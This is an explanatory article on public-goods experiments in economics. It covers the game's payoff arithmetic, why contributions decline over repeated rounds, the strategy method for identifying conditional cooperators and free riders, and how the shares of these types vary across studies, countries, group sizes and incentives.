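# Conditional cooperation and the decline of contributions in public-goods experiments

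## What is a public-goods experiment, and what happens when it is repeated?

A public good, such as a village water system or clean air, is something everyone in a group can use, including people who did nothing to provide it. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the paying to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody provides the good. A public-goods experiment recreates this situation with real money. Participants receive a sum, decide privately how much of it to put into a project that benefits the whole group, and take home what they earn. Economists and other social scientists have run such experiments since the 1970s. They have repeatedly found that people give far more at the start than a purely selfish person would, but give less and less when the game goes on for several rounds.

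Much of the research on that decline concerns conditional cooperation, the readiness to contribute if others do. Chaudhuri (2010), *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, surveyed work since 1995 and found that many participants contribute more when they expect the group to contribute more. Other researchers argue that most participants want to make money and need a few rounds to learn how.

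### The game and its arithmetic

The workhorse is the linear public-goods game. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran a standard version with 140 students in Zurich. Four people sit at separate computers and each receives 20 tokens. Each chooses, without seeing what the others choose, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into the shared project. A token kept earns its owner one point. A token in the project earns all four players 0.4 points each, whoever put it there. A player's earnings for the round are therefore

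20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

The game is "linear" because every token in the project earns the same amount, from the first to the eightieth. The 0.4 that each member earns from one token in the project is the marginal per capita return (MPCR). Four benchmark cases show how the incentives work.

| What the players do | A contributor earns | A non-contributor earns | The group earns |
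|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributes 20, three contribute 0 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

If all four players contribute all their tokens, each earns 32 points. A player who keeps their tokens while the other three contribute everything earns 44, a gain of 12. If the other three contribute nothing, a player earns 20 points by keeping their tokens and 8 by contributing them, so keeping them again earns 12 more. The difference is the same because a player gives up one point for each token contributed and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the others do. Someone who cares only about their own earnings in a single round therefore does best by contributing nothing, whatever they expect the others to do. A player who contributes nothing whatever the others contribute is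 called a free rider.

The group, however, gains from contributions. Each contributed token returns 0.4 points to each of the four players, 1.6 in all, so a player who switches from contributing nothing to contributing everything adds 12 points to the group's total, as the right-hand column shows. Four selfish players end up with 20 points each, but they would each have 32 if they all contributed everything.

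This tension exists only for a certain range of returns. Suchon and Théroude (2025) give the conditions in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*. The MPCR must be below 1, or contributing would cost nothing, and the MPCR times the number of players must be above 1, or contributing would not help the group. With four players, the MPCR must therefore be between 0.25 and 1. Since a player who cares only about money contributes nothing in that range, economists usually interpret a positive contribution as cooperation. This interpretation assumes that participants understand the game, which experimenters take care to check. Fischbacher and Gächter asked their students ten control questions about the payoffs and did not begin until everyone had answered all ten correctly.

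Four players, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 make a convenient reference point, but experimenters change these numbers freely. Some also let players talk, show them one another's earnings, or allow only all-or-nothing contributions. Contribution levels are likely to differ between versions. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay and Rand (2025) varied 14 such features across 360 versions of the game and found that the effect of letting players punish one another depended on the version.

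### One round or many, partners or strangers

In a one-shot game, the players meet for a single round, and the arithmetic above covers the whole game. Most experiments run for several rounds, often ten, and after each round the players learn what their group contributed. They receive a new endowment every round, so nobody can run out of tokens.

Repeating the game does not by itself lead selfish players to cooperate if they know when it will end. They contribute nothing in the last round, because it is a one-shot game. In the round before, they have no future goodwill to protect, so they contribute nothing there either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This reasoning fails if a player suspects that some of the others respond to what they see. Contributing a token loses a player 0.6 points, and each token that someone else contributes later earns the player 0.4. A selfish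 player therefore breaks even if contributing one token now leads the other three to contribute 1.5 extra tokens in total over the remaining rounds. This is plausible in a group that stays together, so a selfish player may contribute generously at first purely as an investment.

For this reason experimenters distinguish two ways of forming groups. Under partner matching, the same people play all the rounds together. Under stranger matching, the computer draws new groups for every round, so a player who gives generously now will usually not be with the same people later to benefit from it. Fischbacher and Gächter chose stranger matching to limit such strategic motives, but they could not remove them altogether. With 24 people in a session and ten rounds, a player had a 72 percent chance of meeting a given other player again, although the game was anonymous and players could not recognise each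 other. Fischbacher and Gächter also suspected that some students were still trying to raise the general level of cooperation in the session.

Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that partners contributed more than strangers. This is consistent with the investment explanation, but also with others, for example that people find it easier to trust a group they have seen behave well.

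Many experimenters also ask each player, before or alongside the decision, how much the other members will contribute on average in the coming round. This estimate is called the player's belief. A contribution is hard to interpret without it, because someone who gives 5 tokens may be matching the 5 they expect from the others, or giving a third of the 15 they expect. Fischbacher and Gächter used beliefs to see how closely contributions followed them in different kinds of player. They had also asked each student, in a separate part of the session, what he or she would give at every possible average contribution by the others. They could then use the student's answer for the average he or she expected in a given round as a prediction, and compare it with the actual contribution.

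They paid a little for accurate guesses, three points for an exact guess and less for a near miss, and kept the payments small so that nobody would use the guess to insure against losses from their contribution. In Zelmer's pooled data, groups whose members had to state their beliefs contributed less. She could not tell why from these data, but asking people what others will do may well remind them that others might contribute nothing.

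### What happens over the rounds

In Zurich the average contribution was 8 tokens out of 20 in the first round. It then fell by about 0.64 tokens a round, with a decline in all six sessions. A straight line fitted to the data reaches about 2 tokens in round ten. In the first round the average student earned about 4.8 points more than if nobody had contributed, out of a possible gain of 12. By the last round the gain was a little over one point. Students' beliefs about how much others would contribute also fell, and in nearly every round of every session the average contribution was somewhat lower than the average belief. Behaviour varied widely, and 14 percent of the students contributed nothing in any of the ten rounds.

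These students played with strangers and stated their beliefs, and on Zelmer's estimates each of those features goes with lower contributions. A start at 40 percent of the endowment is therefore probably on the low side. It is hard to say what a typical start would be, because pooled studies mix designs. Suchon and Théroude collected the individual decisions from 24 published experiments with 7,650 participants, all linear games and most of them with groups of about four and an MPCR near 0.46. Groups whose members had equal endowments contributed 58.6 percent of what they had, averaged over all rounds. That figure is too high for the basic game. In about three in ten of the pooled observations players could punish one another, in 6 percent they could talk, and in a third the experimenter had added some other device, such as a vote or a leader, to encourage cooperation. (Groups with unequal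 endowments, the real subject of the study, managed 45.6 percent.)

The decline in contributions over time is better established than their starting level. Suchon and Théroude list it among the established regularities of these games, along with the fact that people contribute at all. Zelmer found related evidence that participants who had played such games before contributed less than newcomers. *The stability of conditional cooperation* notes that cooperation declines under anonymous repetition but "rarely disappears altogether". Contributions in the Zurich sessions, for example, ended at two tokens.

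Newer attempts to pool the evidence add little so far. In *The Cooperation Puzzle*, Piven and Patel (2025) tried to update Zelmer's work with experiments published since 2003. It was a six-week undergraduate project, and they stopped at the first 20 studies that met their criteria, so its statistical power is small. They found lower average contributions in games with more rounds, as one would expect if people give less as they go on, and higher contributions where the experimenter multiplied the pool by more.

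A much larger new experiment tested how the pattern holds up outside the university laboratory. In Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, 2,591 adults in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Each player received 12 lempiras a round, and the experimenters doubled the pool and split it five ways, so the MPCR was 0.4, as in Zurich. A villager who contributed all 12 lempiras gave up 7.2 whatever the others did, in a region where a day's cash income is about 50. Contributions still averaged just over 7 lempiras in the first round and about 6 in the last.

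Contributions in Honduras fell by roughly 8 percentage points of the endowment, compared with nearly 30 in Zurich. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. The Hondurans played with the same partners in every round, and they did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not reason back from a final round. They were also playing with other villagers, although they did not know which ones.

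In Honduras, individual contributions changed more than the average did. In the first round, 1,527 people gave at least half of their endowment and 1,064 gave less. By the tenth round, 1,250 gave at least half and 1,341 gave less. The number who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave everything stayed at around 220 to 240. From about the third round, contributions clustered around two values, one low and one high, instead of one in the middle, and the spread between people widened by almost a quarter. Players who dropped from the high group to the low group seldom returned. The familiar decline in the average therefore combines people who keep giving for all ten rounds with a growing number who drift down, and an explanation has to account for both.

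A person who wants only money and understands the rules should give nothing in round one, but the students in Zurich gave 8 tokens. A person who cares about the group should still be giving in round ten, since a token in the project still earns the group 1.6 points, but by then most of the giving had stopped. Neither motive alone explains why contributions start high and then fall, so the proposed explanations involve something players learn between the first round and the last. One is that they learn about each other. They came prepared to give if others did, and found that others gave less than they had hoped. The other is that they learn about the game, and gradually work out that giving nothing earns them the most. There is evidence for both. Contributions recovered when James Andreoni restarted the game in a 1988 experiment, which is odd if players had simply learned that giving lowers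 their earnings. But *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* cites evidence from 237 games that people stopped giving sooner where that lesson was easier to learn.

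## How does the strategy method show who cooperates on condition?

In an ordinary public-goods game, someone who would match the group's contributions but expects the others to give nothing will contribute nothing, just like a free rider. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, removed the need to guess what others would give. They asked each participant, with money at stake, how much he or she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other group members.

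Economists call this the strategy method, and the 2001 paper credits it to Reinhard Selten's 1967 work. Fischbacher and Gächter acknowledge that Axel Ockenfels independently developed a similar design in 1999, but the Zurich version became the standard tool.

### The two decisions

Forty-four students took part, all in their first or second semester and none studying economics. They formed eleven groups of four and played the standard game, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. They knew they would play it only once.

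Before deciding anything, each student had to answer ten control questions about the payoffs, and all 44 got all ten right. *Web Appendix for "Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding"* prints the questions from Fischbacher and Gächter's later study, which used the same method. Students had to work out, for instance, what they would earn by putting in 0, 8 or 15 points if the other three put in 30 in total. The answers are 32, 27.2 and 23, so students who worked them out had seen that they would earn less by giving more.

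The students then made two decisions, with no time limit. First, they made the usual choice of how many of their 20 tokens to put into the project without knowing what the others would do. Fischbacher and colleagues called this the unconditional contribution. Then they filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average that the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens, rounded to whole numbers. In each row, students entered how much they would contribute in that case. The completed table is the student's contribution schedule.

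### The die roll

If their answers had no consequences, people could fill in whatever numbers made them look good, so the experimenters used a die to decide whose table would count. Each member of a group had a number from 1 to 4. When everyone had finished, one participant, chosen at random at the start, rolled a four-sided die. The member with that number contributed according to his or her table, and the other three contributed their unconditional amounts. Each student's table had a one-in-four chance of counting.

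Fischbacher and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a group whose unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10. The die picks the fourth player, so her 10 doesn't count. The other three contributed 6 on average, and she had entered 5 in the row for 6, so she contributes 5 and the group's total is 23. The project pays each player 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 points, which gives the following earnings.

| Player | Unconditional contribution | Contribution that counts | Earnings |
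|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 21.2 |
| 4, picked by the die | 10 | 5, from the table | 24.2 |

The procedure gives players a reason to answer honestly. When the computer looks up a row in the fourth player's table, the other three contributions are already fixed, and nothing she entered can change them. If she enters an amount other than what she would want to give at that average, she can only end up with a result she likes less. In effect, the other three players move first, and the fourth sees their average before deciding.

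A player who cares only about money should enter 21 zeros, because each token they contribute lowers their earnings by 0.6 points in every row. This prediction needs no assumption about how the other players think.

The prediction for a selfish player's unconditional contribution does depend on how the fourth player is expected to respond, because a generous contribution might draw more tokens from that player. With these payoffs, the extra tokens are unlikely to make up for the loss. If one of the first three players contributes one more token, the average of the three rises by a third of a token. A fourth player who matches the average exactly then adds a third of a token, which returns 0.13 points to someone who has lost 0.6.

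Because the game has only one round, a subject whose schedule rises with the others' average contribution cannot be trying to build a reputation. Optimism about the others cannot explain the rise either, since each row of the schedule fixes what they give.

### What the students entered

On average, the students entered higher contributions in the rows where the others gave more. But individual schedules differed widely, and Fischbacher and colleagues sorted them into types. The last column shows each type's average contribution in the unconditional decision.

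| Type | Schedule | Students | Mean unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Rises with the others' average | 22 (50%) | 8.4 |
| Free rider | Zero in all 21 rows | 13 (30%) | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped contributor | Rises up to a point, then falls | 6 (14%) | 9.0 |
| Other | None of these patterns | 3 (7%) | 12.7 |

Four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly in every row. A schedule did not have to be so neat to qualify. Sixteen, including those four, never fell from one row to the next. Five more dipped here and there but still showed a strong upward trend, which the researchers tested with a rank correlation, a measure of whether higher averages tend to go with higher entries. (These two counts add up to 21, and the paper does not describe the remaining schedule.)

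The six hump-shaped contributors nearly matched the others' average contribution until it reached 10 tokens, then gave steadily less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three students, one entered a single token in every row and two filled in their tables with no discernible pattern.

The definition of a conditional cooperator is looser than that of a free rider. A single non-zero entry rules someone out as a free rider, while a conditional cooperator may match every token or have entries that rise only from 0 to 2. Burlando and Guala, in *Conditional cooperation*, argued that such strict criteria for the other types probably inflate the number of conditional cooperators. The sample of 44 people was also small, so the margin of error around a share of 50 percent is about 15 percentage points either way. Later researchers have repeated the experiment and refined the classification.

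The mean unconditional contribution over all 44 students was 6.7 tokens, a third of the endowment. The types mostly differed as their schedules would suggest, with free riders giving far less than conditional cooperators. But free riders still gave 2.0 tokens on average, and their contributions varied so much that a few of them must have given a lot. Perhaps those few hoped to encourage the fourth player, or had not thought the two decisions through together.

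### The self-serving bias

Only 11.9 percent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' schedules, or about 55 of 462 (22 schedules of 21 rows each), were higher than the others' average contribution. The rest equalled that average or fell below it. Most conditional cooperators who did not match the average exactly contributed less, which left them with more money.

Fischbacher and colleagues called this behaviour "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias", and the term has stuck. Here "self-serving bias" refers only to the shortfall, not to what psychologists mean by the phrase, which is people's habit of crediting themselves with their successes and blaming circumstances for their failures. Some economists use other names. Cheung (2013), in *New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment from a strategy method experiment*, uses "selfish bias" and points out that researchers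 already spoke of conditional cooperation before 2001.

### From one round to a downward spiral

The 2001 paper ends with a possible explanation for why contributions fall in repeated games. Suppose four players all expect the others to give 10 tokens on average. Any free rider gives nothing, and most conditional cooperators give a little less than 10, so the average is lower than expected. If the players lower their expectations accordingly, each conditional cooperator moves to a lower row of their schedule in the next round, and the average drops again. Fischbacher and colleagues expected contributions to "spiral downwards" at a speed that depends on who is in the group. They thought lasting positive contributions were very unlikely, even though half of their students were willing to cooperate.

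They had measured the free riders and the shortfall that this argument relies on, but the spiral was conjecture because nobody in the experiment played a second round. They called their interpretation tentative. The prediction assumes that people keep the same schedules as they gain experience, follow them when they play repeatedly, and adjust their expectations to what they have seen.

The researchers made one check on whether the schedules were stable. After the experiment, they asked the students to fill in the table again, this time hypothetically, and got almost identical answers. This is good evidence that the students had not answered at random, but weak evidence that their schedules would stay the same during a repeated game, because they had not spent ten rounds watching other people's contributions in between.

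Burlando and Guala objected that the paper offered no evidence that the schedules capture how people behave in repeated games, and tested this themselves. They had 92 people, mostly economics students at the University of Trento, fill in a contribution table and then play 20 rounds of an ordinary game with 20 tokens a round. The table sorted them reasonably well, as those it identified as free riders went on to contribute an average of 4.8 tokens a round, hump-shaped contributors 6.9 and conditional cooperators 10.5.

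Conditional cooperators actually gave about half a token more than the average of their own groups, although their schedules lay mostly below exact matching. Burlando and Guala concluded that the method makes conditional cooperators look less generous than they are, and suggested that groups made up only of such people might sustain their contributions. That does not quite follow, because players in an ordinary game respond to what they expect from the others, and people tend to expect too much. A conditional cooperator who expects the others to give 12 tokens and gives 11 falls short of that expectation, but is still above average if the group gives an average of 10.

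Other comparisons support the sorting of people into types more than the exact numbers in their tables. In *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) had the same people make decisions under both procedures. Those whose tables showed conditional cooperation also cooperated conditionally when they simply chose a contribution, and the free riders gave systematically less than everyone else. Fischbacher and Gächter, who tested the spiral over ten rounds, found that contributions depended more strongly on beliefs about others' contributions than the tables alone implied, and also concluded that the table understates conditional cooperation in repeated play.

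### The same schedule can have different motives

A schedule records how a person responds to others' contributions but not why, though it can rule out some motives. A person who simply enjoys giving, however much others give, should enter the same positive number in every row, and only one of the 44 students did so, always entering a single token. But many motives produce a rising schedule. The 2001 paper left open whether conditional cooperation is a motive in its own right or a consequence of other preferences, such as a concern for fairness.

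A student who enters 8 in the row where the others give 10 may want to repay their generosity, or she may take their behaviour as a guide to what people ought to do. She may dislike being better off than the others, because if she kept all her tokens she would earn 32 points and they would earn 22 on average. She may also have just picked a number near the 10 on the screen, or misunderstood the game despite passing the test.

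Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, tried to separate these explanations by asking each participant to fill in four tables. One used the contributions of the participant's own group members, as in Zurich. In another, the group members' contributions were copied from three people outside the group, so the participant had no deliberate generosity to repay. In a third, a computer drew the contributions at random, which left no human example to follow. In the last, the participant responded to the average of three random numbers unrelated to the group members' contributions, so matching it could not reduce differences in earnings either. Participants' entries still rose strongly with that average, even though repayment, example and fairness had no role.

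Some researchers worry that a participant who has to enter 21 numbers, each beside a different average contribution from the others, may conclude that the experimenter expects the numbers to differ. That participant could fill in a steadily rising schedule without caring what the others did. The dispute over why contributions fall is in large part about how many people are confused in this way.

### What the average hides

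The table also leaves out how the others' contributions are distributed. Three people who each give 10 tokens have the same average as three who give 0, 10 and 20, but only the second group includes a free rider. Cheung notes that a full set of responses in the standard game would need 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 entries, one for each combination of the others' contributions, which is too many for anyone to fill in. The 2001 procedure makes the task manageable by reducing these to 21 averages.

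Cheung made the game small enough to cover every combination of the other players' contributions. Each of 123 students at an Australian university played in a group of three and could give 0, 2, 4 or 6 of their 6 points, so the other two players' contributions could combine in only ten ways. He found 41 conditional cooperators. When the other two players both gave 2, these 41 gave 1.6 points on average. When the others gave 0 and 4, which is the same average, they gave 1.0. The pattern held in the other two pairs of cases he could compare. Conditional cooperators therefore gave less than the others' average even when the others gave equal amounts, and less still when the others gave unequal amounts. The Zurich table cannot separate these two effects because participants had to imagine for themselves how an average of 10 had come about.

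People also differ in how they react to inequality among others' contributions. In *Human cooperation in groups*, van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues (2015) had 240 participants in Groningen choose a contribution for each of ten combinations in which the other three players each gave 0, 10 or 20 points. Excluding the 22 people who gave the same amount in every case, 39.9 percent gave less when the others' contributions were more unequal around the same average, and 25.2 percent gave more. The rest did not respond to inequality or responded inconsistently. When everyone played ten ordinary rounds, those who had given more in response to inequality contributed 72 percent more than those who had given less.

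Asking about the average still makes sense, since Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2015) varied the information that players received in *Conditioning on what?* and found that most conditional cooperators seem to be guided mainly by the average. But players generally contributed more when they could see each individual contribution than when they saw only the average, especially if the others had given similar amounts. Among those who followed a particular person instead of the average, more copied a low contributor than a high one.

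## How common is each type, and does it hold across people and settings?

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, combined data from 17 replications of the 2001 experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and found that the original results largely held up. Conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did.

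### The rules that sort people into types

Thöni and Volk also noticed that the replications did not all classify people by the same criteria. The 2001 paper left some room for this because Fischbacher and colleagues identified hump-shaped schedules by eye, so two researchers could easily disagree about the same person.

*Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games* (Eichenseer and Moser, 2019) summarises Thöni and Volk's refined scheme, which has five types. The scheme keeps free riders, conditional cooperators and hump-shaped contributors from the 2001 paper and adds unconditional cooperators, who enter the same positive amount throughout. The 2001 paper had classed them as "other", a type that now holds only schedules with no clear pattern. Thöni and Volk also replaced the 2001 paper's rank correlation with the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the entries follow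 a straight line. A schedule that rises for most of its length and then drops can still pass the tests for both a conditional cooperator and a hump-shaped contributor, so the scheme needs a further rule for such cases.

Eichenseer and Moser applied these rules to 232 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and classified 79 percent as conditional cooperators. That share is much higher than in Zurich. It is also higher than the 60 percent found under the 2001 rules in six experiments that Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy reanalysed in 2019, in which 551 people in Switzerland, Russia, Britain and France played the standard game. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) adds 265 Hungarians, most of them university students, who answered an online questionnaire without payment. Under the 2001 rules, 80 percent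 of them were conditional cooperators.

| Sample | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2001 experiment | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Switzerland, later experiment | 140 | 51% | 23% | 12% | 14% |
| Britain | 136 | 69% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| France | 40 | 38% | 23% | 15% | 25% |
| Six experiments pooled, including the four above | 551 | 60% | 16% | 7% | 18% |
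| United States, online, refined rules | 232 | 79% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| Hungary, online, unpaid | 265 | 80% | 7% | 1% | 11% |

Conditional cooperators are the largest group in every row, but their share runs from 38 to 80 percent. Chance explains some of this variation. The French sample had 40 people, so its figure could easily be 15 points off in either direction. But the 18-point gap between the British sample and the larger Swiss one is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. "Somewhat more than half" is a reasonable single estimate, though the next group of participants will probably differ from it.

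The types also group together many different schedules. The 551 people in the six experiments entered 397 different schedules, and 381 people entered one that nobody else did. Only two schedules were common: 86 people entered zero in every row, and 44 matched the others' contributions exactly.

### Strong and weak matchers

Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy used a clustering program to merge the most similar schedules into groups, instead of starting from a list of types. They measured how far apart any two schedules were by adding up the differences between them, row by row, and settled on five groups.

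- Own maximisers, 25.8 percent, mostly enter zeros.
- Strong conditional cooperators, 38.8 percent, match the others exactly or almost one for one.
- Weak conditional cooperators, 18.9 percent, raise their contributions by roughly one token for every two.
- Unconditional high contributors, 4.7 percent, give most or all of their tokens whatever happens.
- The remaining 11.8 percent follow various other patterns.

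The 2001 rules would class most of the strong and weak matchers together as conditional cooperators. Of the 328 people in that category, the program grouped 203 with the strong matchers and 77 with the weak ones. It grouped another 24 with the own maximisers because their schedules were so low.

Each participant also made an unconditional contribution, which was not used in the clustering and so provides a separate check on the types. Own maximisers gave 3.2 tokens in that decision, weak matchers 8.2 and strong matchers 10.0. Under the 2001 rules, only the free riders differed, while conditional cooperators, hump-shaped contributors and the rest all gave about the same. Separating strong from weak matchers therefore captures a difference in behaviour that the single label "conditional cooperator" misses.

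### One schedule, several types

*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* argues that someone who always gives less than the others should not count as a cooperator merely because they give more when the others do. It proposes ten categories, checked in a fixed order, and assigns each person to the first that fits. People who always give less than a quarter of their endowment are unconditional free riders. Those who match the others exactly are perfect conditional cooperators. Those who never give less than the others' average, and sometimes give more, are conditional cooperators, while those who never give more and sometimes give less are conditional free riders. People who sometimes give more than the average and sometimes less are conditional contributors, provided their contributions clearly rise with the others'.

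Under these rules, the 80 percent in Hungary split into four distinct types. Perfect matchers make up 42.6 percent of the sample, conditional cooperators in the new sense 16.6 percent, conditional free riders 13.6 percent and conditional contributors 6.4 percent. The two kinds of free rider together make up 24.2 percent, compared with the 6.8 percent who entered only zeros.

For example, a hypothetical player gives one token for every five that the others give on average, rounded down. She gives nothing when the average is 4 or less, one token from 5 to 9, two from 10 to 14, three from 15 to 19, and four at 20.

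| Rule | Her type |
|---|---|
| 2001 rules: entries rise with the others' average | Conditional cooperator |
| Thöni and Volk's refined rules | Conditional cooperator |
| Burlando and Guala: entries stay within 10 percent of exact matching | Not a conditional cooperator |
| Free rider if the average entry is below 10 percent of the endowment | Free rider (she averages 1.6 tokens, or 8 percent) |
| Cluster analysis | Probably an own maximiser |
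| 2025 categories | Unconditional free rider |

The cluster analysis would probably group her with the free riders. Her entries differ by an average of 1.6 tokens a row from a free rider's, and by about 3.4 from those of someone who gives one token for every two the others give. She does respond to the others, so "unconditional" is an odd word for her, but a group of such people would contribute almost nothing. Neither label is wrong, because the 2001 rules are based on the direction of her response and the newer ones on the amount she gives.

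The 2025 categories have their own weakness because they depend on exact matching. A person who matches in 20 rows and gives one token less in the last becomes a conditional free rider, in the same category as someone who gives a third of what the others give. Cluster analysis classifies the first person as a strong matcher. The figure of 42.6 percent perfect matchers also needs some caution. Only 8 percent of the 551 people in the paid experiments matched exactly, and exact matching costs nothing when no money is involved. Nearly half of the Hungarians also got at least one of two questions about the payoffs wrong. Among the 138 who answered both correctly, 55 percent were perfect matchers, compared with about 29 percent of the others.

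### Samples outside the usual laboratories

Most of the evidence comes from students in a few rich countries. Most of the available studies listed in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* come from the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Germany. Only one listed sample, from Denmark, represented a country's population. The Hungarian sample was 71 percent students.

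Within these limits, comparisons between countries suggest that the types rank in the same order but their proportions differ. When Herrmann and Thöni repeated the Zurich experiment with 160 people in Russia, well over half were again conditional cooperators, but only about 7 percent were free riders, compared with 30 percent in Zurich in 2001. In a 2008 comparison across three continents by Kocher and colleagues, 80.6 percent of the American sample were conditional cooperators. Eichenseer and Moser, who report that figure, note that it is close to their own 79.3 percent, although the two studies were a decade apart and used different rules. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, cite a 2023 comparison of the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey by Weber and colleagues as evidence that the distribution of types is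 similar across cultures.

Free riders are four times as common in one sample as in another, so "similar" is a loose description here. The small samples and the differences in rules and recruitment make it hard to say how much of the variation is due to country. For example, the Americans in Eichenseer and Moser's experiment were experienced online workers, and the Swiss were first-year students.

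### Larger groups

A person might match the contributions of three others but not of thirty. This is hard to test with the strategy method, which rolls a die to pick the one player whose contribution table counts, so that players have a reason to fill in their tables truthfully. That incentive weakens as the group grows. In a group of 30, each table has only a one-in-30 chance of counting, so the choices in it are close to hypothetical.

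Gächter and Marino Fages therefore ran the standard method alongside a new version in which the table and the unconditional contribution are equally likely to count, whatever the size of the group. In one experiment, 936 people played in groups of three or nine, with a return of 0.4 or 0.8 per token. In another, 1,200 people played in groups of three or 30. The return per member in the groups of 30 was 0.04 or 0.08, so that a token earned the whole group 1.2 or 2.4, the same as in the groups of three. The distribution of types was very similar across group sizes and returns, and similar under the two methods, so the fading incentive had little effect on it. This also makes it less likely that the missing payments alone explain the Hungarian results, though a one-in-30 chance of real money is still more of an incentive than no chance.

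Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, had the same people fill in schedules for groups of different sizes. Like Gächter and Marino Fages, they found that the share of conditional cooperators did not change with group size. The schedules implied that conditional cooperators expected others to be more cooperative in larger groups, and this expectation was correct. In Gächter and Marino Fages' experiments, by contrast, neither beliefs nor contributions rose with group size.

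### Bigger temptations

Payoffs have a clearer effect when researchers vary them for the same person. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) used a two-player game in which the first player cooperates or defects, and the second sees that move before choosing. If both cooperate, each gets 500 points. If the second player defects against a cooperator, the second player gets 600 or 800 points, depending on the version, and the first gets between 20 and 180. A second player who copies the first player's move is a conditional cooperator, and one who always defects is a free rider.

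The researchers had 138 Americans play eight versions of the game online, without learning any results until the end. Only 26 percent responded the same way in all eight, half of them as free riders and half as conditional cooperators. The rest cooperated less when defecting paid them more, and more when defecting would have cost the first player more.

A person's type can change like this even when her preferences stay the same. Suppose the second player dislikes being ahead, and values an outcome at her own points minus 0.3 for every point by which she is ahead. If both players cooperate, nobody is ahead and the outcome is worth 500 to her. In one of the eight versions, defecting gives her 600 and the first player 20, which is worth 600 − 0.3 × 580 = 426 to her, so she cooperates. In another, defecting gives her 800 and the first player 180, which is worth 800 − 0.3 × 620 = 614, so she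 defects. An experimenter who ran only the first of these games would record her as a conditional cooperator, and one who ran only the second would record her as a free rider.

*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) also reports a second study with 64 games, which estimated how much weight each person put on other people's payoffs and how erratically they chose. Most participants put a clearly positive weight on what others earned. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" and results from the interaction between the incentives and a person's underlying preferences. They concede that models in which people simply choose with some randomness can also produce the pattern in the eight games.

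This fits poorly with the public-goods evidence. When the return per token rises from 0.4 to 0.8, a contributor loses 0.2 points per token instead of 0.6, so free riding becomes far less tempting, but Gächter and Marino Fages found much the same types at both returns. Thöni and Volk likewise found similar shares of conditional cooperators in experiments with different returns and group sizes. One possible reason is that the types are coarse. A person whose schedule rises is a conditional cooperator whether she matches 30 percent of the others' average or 90 percent, so she can respond strongly to a better return and keep the same label. In the two-player game she has to choose all or nothing, so a moderate shift in her willingness to cooperate changes her type. Participants in the two-player games also had to answer eight control questions about the payoffs before each version, which must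 have drawn their attention to what had changed.

The mix of types can change even if the payoffs stay the same. In a maintenance game, the tokens start in the shared project and players decide how many to take out. Gächter and Marino Fages cite two earlier experiments in which conditional cooperators were rarer, and free riders more common, in the maintenance game than in the usual game, where players put tokens in.

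### The same shares, different people

The pooled replications measure how common conditional cooperators are in a population, not whether the same people cooperate conditionally each time. A population could be 60 percent conditional cooperators in both March and August even if many individuals had changed type in between. Checking whether individuals stay the same type requires testing the same people more than once.

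In 2012, Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok tested whether types are stable by asking people to fill in contribution schedules three times over five months. Gächter and colleagues report that half of the participants followed the same pattern all three times, and that 71 percent of these were conditional cooperators. So roughly 35 percent of the whole sample were conditional cooperators on every occasion. Gächter and colleagues call this remarkable stability. If each person drew a type at random on each occasion, with the shares found in the six pooled experiments, about 22 percent would draw the same type three times, less than half the actual figure. But the other half of the participants changed type at least once, so a single test is weak evidence that a particular person is a conditional cooperator.

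Some of those changes probably mean little. A schedule near the border between two types can cross it because of a few different entries, and the invented player above would cross several borders if she gave a token or two more. Other studies found less stability. Muller and colleagues repeated a public-goods game five times in 2008, and only 37 percent of their participants always chose the same strategy, although 69 percent of those who had cooperated conditionally in any of the first four games did so again in the fifth. Brosig and colleagues had the same people play two-player games three times within three months and found that conditional cooperation became rarer. (Change within a single session, after people have seen what others do, is part of the dispute over the decline.)

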